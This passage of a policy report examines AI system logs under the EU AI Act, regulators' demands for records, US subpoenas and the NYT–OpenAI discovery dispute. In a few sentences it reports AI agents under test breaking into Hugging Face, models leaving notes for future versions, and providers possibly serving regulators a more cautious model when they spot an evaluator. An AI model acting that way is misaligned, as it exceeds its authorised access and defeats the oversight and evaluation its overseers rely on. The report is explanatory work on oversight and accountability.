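The postponement did not cover Articles 72 and 73. Mahale concludes that system providers have had to investigate serious incidents since August 2, 2026, but that for another 16 months nobody has to keep the logs an investigation would need. The same applies to Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

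Mahale's reading follows the dates in the Act, but these provisions may achieve little before December 2027. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is among the postponed rules. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could argue on either ground that it has nothing to report yet, though a cautious one would report anyway and keep the supporting logs.

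### What the Act does not require

The Act does not require companies to store full prompts and outputs. A hiring tool's log could contain the time, the applicant's score and a code for the reason, but omit the CV and the model's text, which protects applicants' privacy. Timestamps alone would hardly satisfy Article 12, because nobody could use them to identify a pattern of discriminatory scores. To monitor such patterns, Punzi and colleagues suggest logging inputs, outputs and metadata, which is a sensible standard, though the Act does not require it.

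The Act's logging articles do not require tamper-proofing. A company may keep its log in an ordinary file that its administrators can edit, with no hash chain or outside timestamp. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, but this doesn't stop a company from rewriting its own records. The Act also provides no way to prove which model version produced an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* finds that the Act points towards a need for such proof without defining a mechanism.

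These articles give the public, including researchers and journalists, no right to see the logs. Authorities will be able to request them under separate powers in the Act, but must treat what they receive as confidential.

The logging duty in Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover most customer service bots, programming assistants and general chatbots. The large studies of ChatGPT and Claude conversations used records that the companies kept for their own reasons and that the Act's logging rules would not normally have required.

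Even a log that meets the legal requirements may not contain the information an evaluator needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to show that people could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. For example, a log could show that loan officers accepted 10,000 recommendations in a row without showing whether they could have spotted a bad one.

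The Act prescribes no log format, so an ordinary monitoring tool that records the relevant events could comply. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* therefore goes too far in claiming that general-purpose monitoring tools can't satisfy the Act unless their designers had legal evidence in mind.

### The postponement and who escapes it

The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation on July 8, 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the logging duties would have begun. The Parliament and Council said they acted because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Companies would have faced higher costs trying to comply with rules whose technical details did not yet exist.

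The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. It may take longer for systems already in use. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. Other systems that reach the market before the cut-off date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If a single unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 12.

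Tools built on commercial models may lose this exemption sooner than others, because their makers have to switch models when the provider retires the old one. The Act doesn't settle whether switching models counts as a significant change in design, but there is a strong case that it does when the model produces the scores. An evaluator should ask when the tool first went on sale in the EU and what its maker has changed since the cut-off date.

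The rules for Annex I products may also become narrower. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including Articles 12, 13, 19 and 25. The logging rules for AI in medical devices could therefore differ from those for hiring tools.

### The two logging standards

Companies will look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 lacks. If the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Mahale searched for such a reference under the AI Act in September 2026 and found none.

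The European standard on logging is still a draft, and its text may change. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, put the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, May 2026), out for comment until August 20. Its table of contents lists sections on choosing which events to log, storage and retention, log protection, and privacy, so the final standard could add some of the protection against tampering that the Act leaves out.

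The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which an EU-focused standards website lists as a final draft. According to its abstract, the standard describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and a model for organising the information. A shared format would help evaluators compare logs from different companies, but an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

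Mahale doubts that the standards have a firm basis for requiring detailed logs. The Act leaves the detail to the logging standard, but the Commission's request to the standards bodies describes that standard's content in 32 words and requires only that it cover everything in Article 12 of the Act. The drafters may still specify useful contents, but the request doesn't oblige them to.

Few outsiders can follow those choices as the drafters make them. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

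### A complaint on day 75

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool that a software firm first put on the market after December 2, 2027. The tool sends each CV to a cloud model, and the model's provider deletes its copy after 30 days. On January 10, 2028, the tool gives an applicant a low score, and the employer rejects her. Seventy-five days later, on March 25, she complains that the tool marked her down because of her age.

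The model provider deleted its copy on February 9, so a contractual promise to stop deleting records on request would take effect 45 days too late. Which other records survive depends on the contracts.

| Contract | What survives on day 75 | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The tool writes its log to the employer's own cloud account | Everything the tool logged, perhaps including the prompt, score and model name | The employer must keep it until at least July 10 |
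| The software firm hosts the tool and keeps logs for six months | The same records, held by the firm | The firm has the duty; the employer shares it if it also has control |
| The software firm hosts the tool and deletes its logs after 30 days | No log | The firm breached Article 19, unless another law required earlier deletion |
| The tool stores nothing and relies on the model provider's copy | No log | The firm probably breached Article 12; nobody clearly breached a duty to keep the log |
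| The employer keeps the log, and the model provider agrees to keep metadata for a year | The employer's log, plus the exact model version and filter results | The employer has the duty to keep its log; the metadata survives because of the contract |

Under the first contract, the employer might comply with the Act and still have too little information to answer the complaint. If the log contains only a time and a score, it shows that the tool rated the applicant poorly but not what text the model received. If it also contains the full prompt, an evaluator can resubmit the application with a different date of birth, provided the model is still available.

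Under the third and fourth contracts, the employer may still have the CV and the rejection letter in its personnel files. An evaluator could run the CV through the current tool, but without a log, nobody could show that the tool used the same instructions and model version in January. A fair score in March would therefore not prove that the January score was fair.

An employer that has a log should suspend the log's deletion on the day the complaint arrives. By then, only 107 days remain of the six months that began on January 10, and Article 26 does not extend the period when someone complains. The employer should also ask the software firm in writing to preserve its records, including the system prompt and the tool's version history.

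The complaint may also lead to an incident report, because age discrimination in hiring can breach EU law protecting fundamental rights. Without logs, the software firm will find it harder to establish whether its tool caused the rejection, and might therefore conclude that it has no incident to report. Article 73 reduces that risk by requiring a report when a causal link is reasonably likely, but the firm still needs some evidence to judge this.

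If the same events took place in January 2027, each contract would leave the same records on day 75, but the Act would not yet require either the employer or the software firm to keep any.

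## How regulators can demand logs and model access

The EU AI Act gives a rejected applicant no right to see the log of the tool that scored her, but regulators can demand it. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act for AI systems, can ask for records and test a system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has similar powers over some AI systems and can also evaluate general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. US regulators have no comparable AI law and mostly rely on subpoenas.

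### The EU's powers over high-risk systems

According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the Act covers any company that puts systems or models on the EU market, wherever it is based. A US company therefore can't cite its location as a reason to refuse a request.

| Article | Who can use it, and when | What it covers | Main limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | A national authority, on a reasoned request | A high-risk system's logs and proof that the system complies | Only logs that the system provider controls | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for a false or incomplete answer |
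| 74 | A market surveillance authority, when its tasks require it | Documentation and development data; source code | Source code only as a last resort | The same |
| 75(3) | A market surveillance authority that can't finish an investigation | Information about the underlying general-purpose model | The AI Office decides what is relevant | None of its own |
| 75a | The AI Office, for systems it supervises | Records, inspections, access to systems, retention orders | Use only for the purposes of the Act | €7.5 million or 1%, for a false or incomplete answer |
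| 77 | A body protecting fundamental rights, when its mandate requires it | Records that companies keep under the Act | Access goes through the market surveillance authority | None of its own |
| 91 | The Commission, to check a model provider's compliance | Documentation and other necessary information | The request must concern the model provider's own duties | €15 million or 3% |
| 92 | The AI Office, when documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation | €15 million or 3% |

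For most companies, the higher of the two amounts is the maximum.

Article 21 is the only one of these provisions that expressly mentions logs. The authority has to give reasons for its request but doesn't have to prove a breach first. Article 21 is one of the postponed rules, so it starts to apply at the same time as the logging duties.

Article 21 binds only the system provider, but the employer may hold the log. The authority can still obtain it, because *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, applies the EU's general law on product inspections, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI systems and extends it to deployers such as the employer. Under that regulation, an authority can require a company to hand over relevant documents and data wherever it stores them.

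Article 74 also grants authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train, validate and test it. These records show how the provider built the system, but not how it treated people once deployed. For example, an authority could use them to find out whether the training data left out older applicants, but it would need logs to find out how the deployed system scored older applicants.

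The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and only if it has first tried other tests or found them insufficient. This protects trade secrets without hindering the authority much, if it can get what it needs elsewhere. For a tool built on a commercial model, the most important part of the code is often the system prompt, which a good log would contain.

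An authority can also test a product without identifying itself. Regulation 2019/1020 allows inspectors to acquire samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do so remotely. For a hiring tool, inspectors could open an ordinary account and submit invented CVs.

The underlying model is harder to investigate when another company supplies it. The European Commission's *Article 75* lets an authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a general-purpose model if the authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information and can't finish its investigation without it. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to pass on the information it considers relevant.

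By that time, a model provider that deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days will probably have no filter result for the applicant's CV. It could still explain how its filters worked and say when it updated the model. The provider might also argue that one customer's traffic isn't information "related to the general-purpose AI model", and the Act doesn't settle this. The authority would be wise to ask the model provider directly, on the first day, to keep the records.

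An equality body investigating age discrimination can use *Article 77* of the EU AI Act to get records that companies create or keep under the Act. Since the 2026 amendment, it has to get them from the market surveillance authority. This spares companies duplicate requests but makes the equality body dependent on another agency's speed. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had already pressed for changes to help such bodies obtain, understand and use the documents. Without technical help, a discrimination lawyer can make little sense of a file of scores and reason codes.

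### The AI Office as supervisor of AI systems

The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first covers systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or a company in the same corporate group also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU designates under a separate law. National authorities still supervise AI in products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions.

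The same model can therefore fall under different regulators. The AI Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a software firm's hiring tool built on an OpenAI model. The bank's loan assistant falls under the national financial supervisor. The AI Office has no authority over an independent deployer. If an employer misuses a chatbot, one regulator may therefore have to examine the employer's records while another examines the chatbot company's.

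Article 75a of the EU AI Act sets out how the AI Office can investigate the systems it supervises. The Office can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline to answer, though any answer must be correct. It can also issue a formal decision, which the company can challenge at the EU's Court of Justice. The article mentions fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such a decision. It doesn't mention fines for failing to answer, but a company would be unwise to assume it can ignore a decision, since even an incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

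The AI Office can inspect a company remotely or in person. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal records for as long as the inspection requires. If a company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't question whether the investigation is necessary.

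The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them, and to retain all data needed to assess compliance. These two powers matter most for evaluation. The retention order works like a court's preservation order, except that the AI Office can issue it itself.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a chatbot manipulates vulnerable users in a way the Act prohibits, and the company deletes conversations after 30 days. If the AI Office requests a sample and gives the company a month to reply, every conversation from before the request could be gone by the time the company answers. If it orders the company on the first day to stop deleting conversations, it preserves the previous 30 days of them and can argue later about which ones it needs to read.

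This power extends beyond high-risk systems, so it can cover general chatbots that the Act's logging rules leave out. Article 75a is unclear on whether the AI Office could order a company to store text that it would otherwise never keep, for instance under zero data retention. Users would lose some privacy under such an order, so the AI Office should limit it to the conversations at issue.

Article 74 gives national authorities no express power to order the retention of logs. When an authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the relevant logs are kept for only 30 days, the Office should order their retention before it decides.

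### Access to general-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over companies that develop general-purpose models, regardless of what products other companies build on them. *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission request the model's required documentation and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request.

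Deployment logs could count as "further information", but only if they bear on the model provider's own duties. For example, providers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents, so the Commission could ask for records of an incident to check whether the provider reported it properly. The Commission would find it harder to justify asking for a bank's loan conversations to investigate the bank.

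If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets the rules for these tests. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can require access to the API, the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also require the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. It can require every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the provider must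 not impose restrictions that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot limit evaluators to a few queries an hour.

This is deeper access than any API customer gets, but only to a model. The Commission might still claim the right to read retained customer conversations, since employees can sometimes read them. Article 91 is a better basis for that demand because it covers information, and a narrow request for records would intrude less on users than general access to a company's internal systems.

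Outside experts must be independent of AI providers. To judge this, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contract between the expert and an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible because many people with experience testing frontier models have worked under contract with the companies that make them. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

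### What a provider can learn from the regulator's tests

A log of the regulator's tests would show the provider what the regulator suspects. The provider could then fix only the failures that the regulator is testing for, or recognise the regulator's account and serve it a more cautious version of the model. The ARC Prize Foundation had a related worry when it declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5.

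The implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Logs that outsiders could use to study a provider would also help the provider study them. An inspector with an undercover account has less protection, because the provider still records the inspector's prompts, even though it doesn't know whose they are.

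If logs are switched off and someone steals the credentials of an expert with access to model weights, the provider has fewer records that could reveal the theft. Experts must therefore maintain their own security measures, which the Commission must assess before appointing them.

The provider also loses its record of what the testers did, which it may need to dispute the results. It has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can see the documents they mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under strict terms. This access protects the provider only if the testers keep complete transcripts, so the Commission should log its own tests as carefully as a bank logs its loan assistant, and deposit digests with a third party so that neither side can alter the record.

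The Commission's powers to request information from model providers, evaluate their models and fine them took effect on August 2, 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers, and it can send a request without announcing it. No authority can have used Article 21 to obtain logs yet, because it does not apply before December 2027.

### Subpoenas in the United States

American regulators have investigated AI companies mainly under consumer protection law. State attorneys general issue investigative subpoenas, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, issues civil investigative demands. Both can require documents, written answers and testimony, usually without a judge's prior approval. A company can ask to have a demand narrowed, and if it refuses to comply, the regulator has to ask a court to enforce it. Since *United States v.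 Morton Salt Co.* (1950), federal courts have generally enforced demands that fall within the agency's authority, are specific enough and ask for reasonably relevant information.

Alabama's demand to OpenAI shows how far a subpoena can reach. The state's attorney general issued it on August 20, 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and gave the company 25 days to respond. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. Among other things, it seeks:

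- all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it
- the name of every employee involved
- every network, account and device that the intrusion touched
- the safety measures in place during the tests
- the names of staff who had raised concerns about testing, and documents about those concerns
- records of any notes that a model left for future versions of itself

The first of the 16 requests would cover the agents' transcripts, although none of them mentions logs or transcripts. That request is also broader than what METR's investigators received, since OpenAI chose the dates their investigation covered. The subpoena doesn't require OpenAI to let the state query the model, so Alabama could learn what the agents did in July but couldn't test whether they would do it again.

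The instructions address several problems that evaluators face. OpenAI must produce any records it controls, wherever they are stored, which avoids an argument about whose server holds them. It must preserve relevant records, report any loss immediately, and, if a document was destroyed, explain who destroyed it, when and why. Databases must stay in a usable format and come with any keys needed to read them. An employee must swear that the search was thorough and that the company withheld nothing except legally privileged material.

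The subpoena is weaker on privacy because it lets OpenAI mask only privileged passages, not personal data. Records of a break-in could contain passwords and the private files of Hugging Face's users, who did nothing to prompt the investigation. The state could have asked for masked copies first and the originals only where it needed them.

According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), the investigation will establish whether OpenAI broke the state's deceptive trade practices law or other consumer protection laws. It is unclear what OpenAI produced by the September 14 deadline.

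Other inquiries have sought different records. Before suing OpenAI in June, Florida demanded information on how the company handles users' threats to harm themselves or others (GigaLaw, *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*). On June 12, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). It covered advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, protections for minors and older users, AI models and internal policies (HNGN, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads*). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively".

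California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The incident was one of many by then. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. Those organisations may have server logs that OpenAI can't edit, so a regulator could compare those logs with whatever OpenAI produces.

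On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, and it can compare what a company told customers with its internal records. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", but we can't tell from that promise which records OpenAI has handed over.

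*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation also covers METR. An evaluator's notes and copies of transcripts could give a regulator a useful second source. But companies may share less with evaluators if they expect a regulator to obtain the material later, so an evaluator should agree with companies in advance on how it will respond to a subpoena.

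Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, to ask how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. These orders suit questions about a whole industry better than subpoenas do, because the FTC can ask every company the same questions and compare the answers.

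### State reporting laws and federal proposals

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require reports that companies write themselves. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

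Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in by an AI agent at another company would not automatically count. The law has one record-keeping duty. A developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a published document must keep the full version for five years. The full version could help an investigator check a safety report, but the duty doesn't cover customer conversations.

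New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Under either law, a regulator that doubts a report would still need a subpoena to see the logs behind it.

Congress has not passed a law that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, reports that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would do so. An evaluator on the premises could see a log before the company deletes it, whereas a subpoena usually arrives after an incident. But the draft would have to say which records the evaluator may open, because working on the premises doesn't by itself give anyone the right to read customers' conversations.

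### Whether a regulator's access helps anyone else

EU authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, and they may use what the AI Office collects under Article 75a only for the Act's purposes. A university researcher therefore can't ask the AI Office for a chatbot's logs, and the rejected applicant can't ask it for records to support a compensation claim. In the United States, what companies produce in response to an FTC civil investigative demand is generally exempt from public records requests.

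There are good reasons for these limits. Without them, a competitor could use a regulator to learn a rival's methods, and a user's conversation about an illness could end up in a public archive. Companies would also fight every request harder. But these reasons don't justify withholding a failure rate when disclosing it wouldn't identify anyone or reveal a company's methods.

Other authorities benefit most, because the AI Office must share what its outside experts learn with the relevant national authorities, and equality bodies can get records through Article 77. The experts also gain access, and the assessed company doesn't control their method. But they work for the Commission, and their duty of confidentiality limits what they can publish.

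If a regulator takes a company to court, the complaint can quote internal records and a trial can make some of them public. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, the same day the FTC sent its demands. A regulator that closes a case or settles early may publish very little.

The FTC's studies come closest to helping everyone, because the agency can publish its findings while withholding trade secrets. In January 2025 its staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, based on answers to information orders it had sent a year earlier. A regulator with access to deployment logs could publish a similar report on failures, stating how many conversations it sampled, how many failures it found and how it defined a failure. Other researchers couldn't check the conversations, but they could criticise the method and see whether the next study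 found an improvement.

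## Obtaining records after someone has been harmed

Regulators seldom pass on the records they collect, so a person harmed by an AI system usually needs another way to get them. Users can download conversations from their accounts, and in Europe people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Someone who plans to sue can send a preservation letter telling the company to stop deleting relevant records, then ask a court to order the company to disclose them. Police can apply for a warrant.

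People tend to try these routes in roughly that order, starting with the cheapest. Sending the preservation letter first is safer, because a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may otherwise delete the important ones while it considers another request.

### What people can get without a court

Someone who can still log in to a chatbot account can usually export its history. A bereaved family may also find conversations on the dead person's phone. Police often search phones, so they don't need to ask the AI company for the conversations, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Both the export and the phone may be missing conversations the user deleted, and neither will show whether the company's filters flagged a message or its staff read it.

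A rejected loan applicant has no chat account to export if a bank officer typed the questions into the AI system. In the EU, she can request a copy of her personal data from the bank under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She doesn't have to pay or give a reason. The bank must answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

Under the GDPR, an applicant could ask a bank for her application as the model received it, the model's recommendation and the officer's notes. The bank should include data that a cloud company stores for it. It may protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, but under the GDPR's recitals, these concerns should not lead it to refuse all information.

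A provider's 30-day log can be deleted during the month a company has to answer an access request. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require a company to keep their data when it no longer needs the data but they need them for a legal claim. The applicant should request access and preservation in the same letter.

The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, so parents generally can't use Article 15 to get a dead child's conversations unless national law gives them that right. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the communications regulator Ofcom require some online services to preserve a deceased child's data for a coroner.

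Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used Article 15 to seek information about automated decisions, including the data behind their ratings, pay, allocation of work and dismissals. An Amsterdam court rejected many of their requests in 2021, but the city's Court of Appeal largely reversed this in April 2023. It found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic, so those drivers had a right to an explanation. It also ordered Ola to disclose information about the fraud scores it gave drivers.

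Both companies had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as grounds for refusal. Uber failed to comply fully, and in October 2023, more than three years after the first lawsuit, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified what an explanation must contain in a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims some information is a trade secret, it must give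 that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

A company that uses a language model could show whether a detail affected its decision on an application by running the application again with that detail changed, but the applicant couldn't check the result without access to the log and the same model version.

The right to an explanation is also clearest for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but the bank will say that its officer makes the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A gateway log showing that officers accepted nearly every recommendation would therefore strengthen the applicant's case.

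People can also pool the data they obtain. In 2025 Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how Uber sets pay, using records of about 1.5 million trips that 258 UK drivers had obtained through access requests. Uber did not choose the drivers or control the analysis. But the drivers had volunteered, so their experience may differ from that of other drivers, and the researchers could study only what Uber disclosed.

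### Preservation letters and discovery

In the United States, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A preservation letter makes it hard for the company to say it didn't expect one. The letter should identify the account and dates, and ask the company to keep filter results, staff reviews and the model version as well as the conversations.

The letter is not a court order, and a company may ignore it or read it narrowly. Under the federal rules, if the company loses electronic records that it should have kept and can't replace, a judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge may tell a jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. This intent is hard to prove when software deletes everything on schedule.

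After filing a lawsuit, a claimant can demand documents and question employees under oath during discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence.

Discovery also exposes the claimant's own records. A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health. TechSpot reports that the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about his father's remark about a possible settlement. The defendant in a lawsuit over an AI system is likely to ask for all of the claimant's conversations, including those unrelated to the injury.

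### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI called such reproduction "a rare bug". The newspaper could not test how often it happened in real use without a sample of real conversations.

Much of the public account of what followed comes from a sanctions motion that the Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI filed in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The motion quotes court orders and hearings, but it presents one side's case, and many passages are redacted in the public version.

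The Times sent OpenAI a letter on January 23, 2024, asking it to preserve users' requests and ChatGPT's answers. A year later, the publishers told the court that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. OpenAI replied that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

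The order covered temporary chats and those that users had deleted (Belanger, 2025, *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*). OpenAI objected that these users had no connection to the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they are infringing copyright.

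The order required OpenAI to keep everyone's deleted chats, including conversations about illness, work and family. OpenAI could instead have kept a random sample of the chats due for deletion and deleted the rest. The sample would have been enough to estimate a rate. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it.

The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step.

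OpenAI changed its position before delivering the sampled conversations. In a November 14 letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) defended a plan to search the sample for text that matched the publishers' articles and provide only the conversations containing it. The company said that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

Wang rejected the plan and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. Those without copied articles were relevant too, because they could support or undermine OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other purposes. Calculating any failure rate also requires counting them. If OpenAI had delivered only the matches, the publishers would have had examples of copying but no independent way to check how complete the search was. A search for matching text can also miss a close paraphrase.

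Stein upheld this order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, the National Law Review reported. This doesn't fully answer the privacy objection, because people who confide in a chatbot don't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read what they wrote. The other safeguards matter more. OpenAI removed or masked identifying details, although a long conversation can still identify someone who never gives a name. The company also says it imposed access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

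OpenAI first delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". The company provided a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say this version still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

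The publishers also dispute whether the sample is representative. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals after Wang's preservation order, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together these make up about 9% of the sample. If the replaced conversations differed from their replacements, the rate measured from the sample could be wrong. The publishers also say the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages before answering, which is one way it might reproduce a recent article.

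Even a perfect sample would have covered only ChatGPT's consumer service. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and told them it does not control its business customers' logs. Someone harmed by a product built on an OpenAI model would therefore have to get most of the evidence from the company that deployed the product.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The conversations predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop its models reproducing copyrighted text. Later conversations show only the copying that the filter failed to stop, so the older ones are better evidence of what the models did without it. The judge left the privacy safeguards to a confidential settlement conference, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026)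 report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*.

The publishers allege that OpenAI had stripped identifying details from 78 million of these conversations by June 2023, and that it misled the court for two years about its ability to search its logs. They base this largely on the testimony of an OpenAI employee whom the court ordered to testify again after finding him poorly prepared the first time. They want the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to instruct the jury that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. If the court agreed, the jury would treat the substantial copying as a fact, although nobody had measured how often it happened.

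In August OpenAI answered that the publishers had mischaracterised events and that it had followed routine practice for a heavily contested case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the sanctions motion. At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a decision on the main question, whether OpenAI's copying was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

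Few claimants could afford a dispute like this. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies by July 2026.

### Families with and without the conversations

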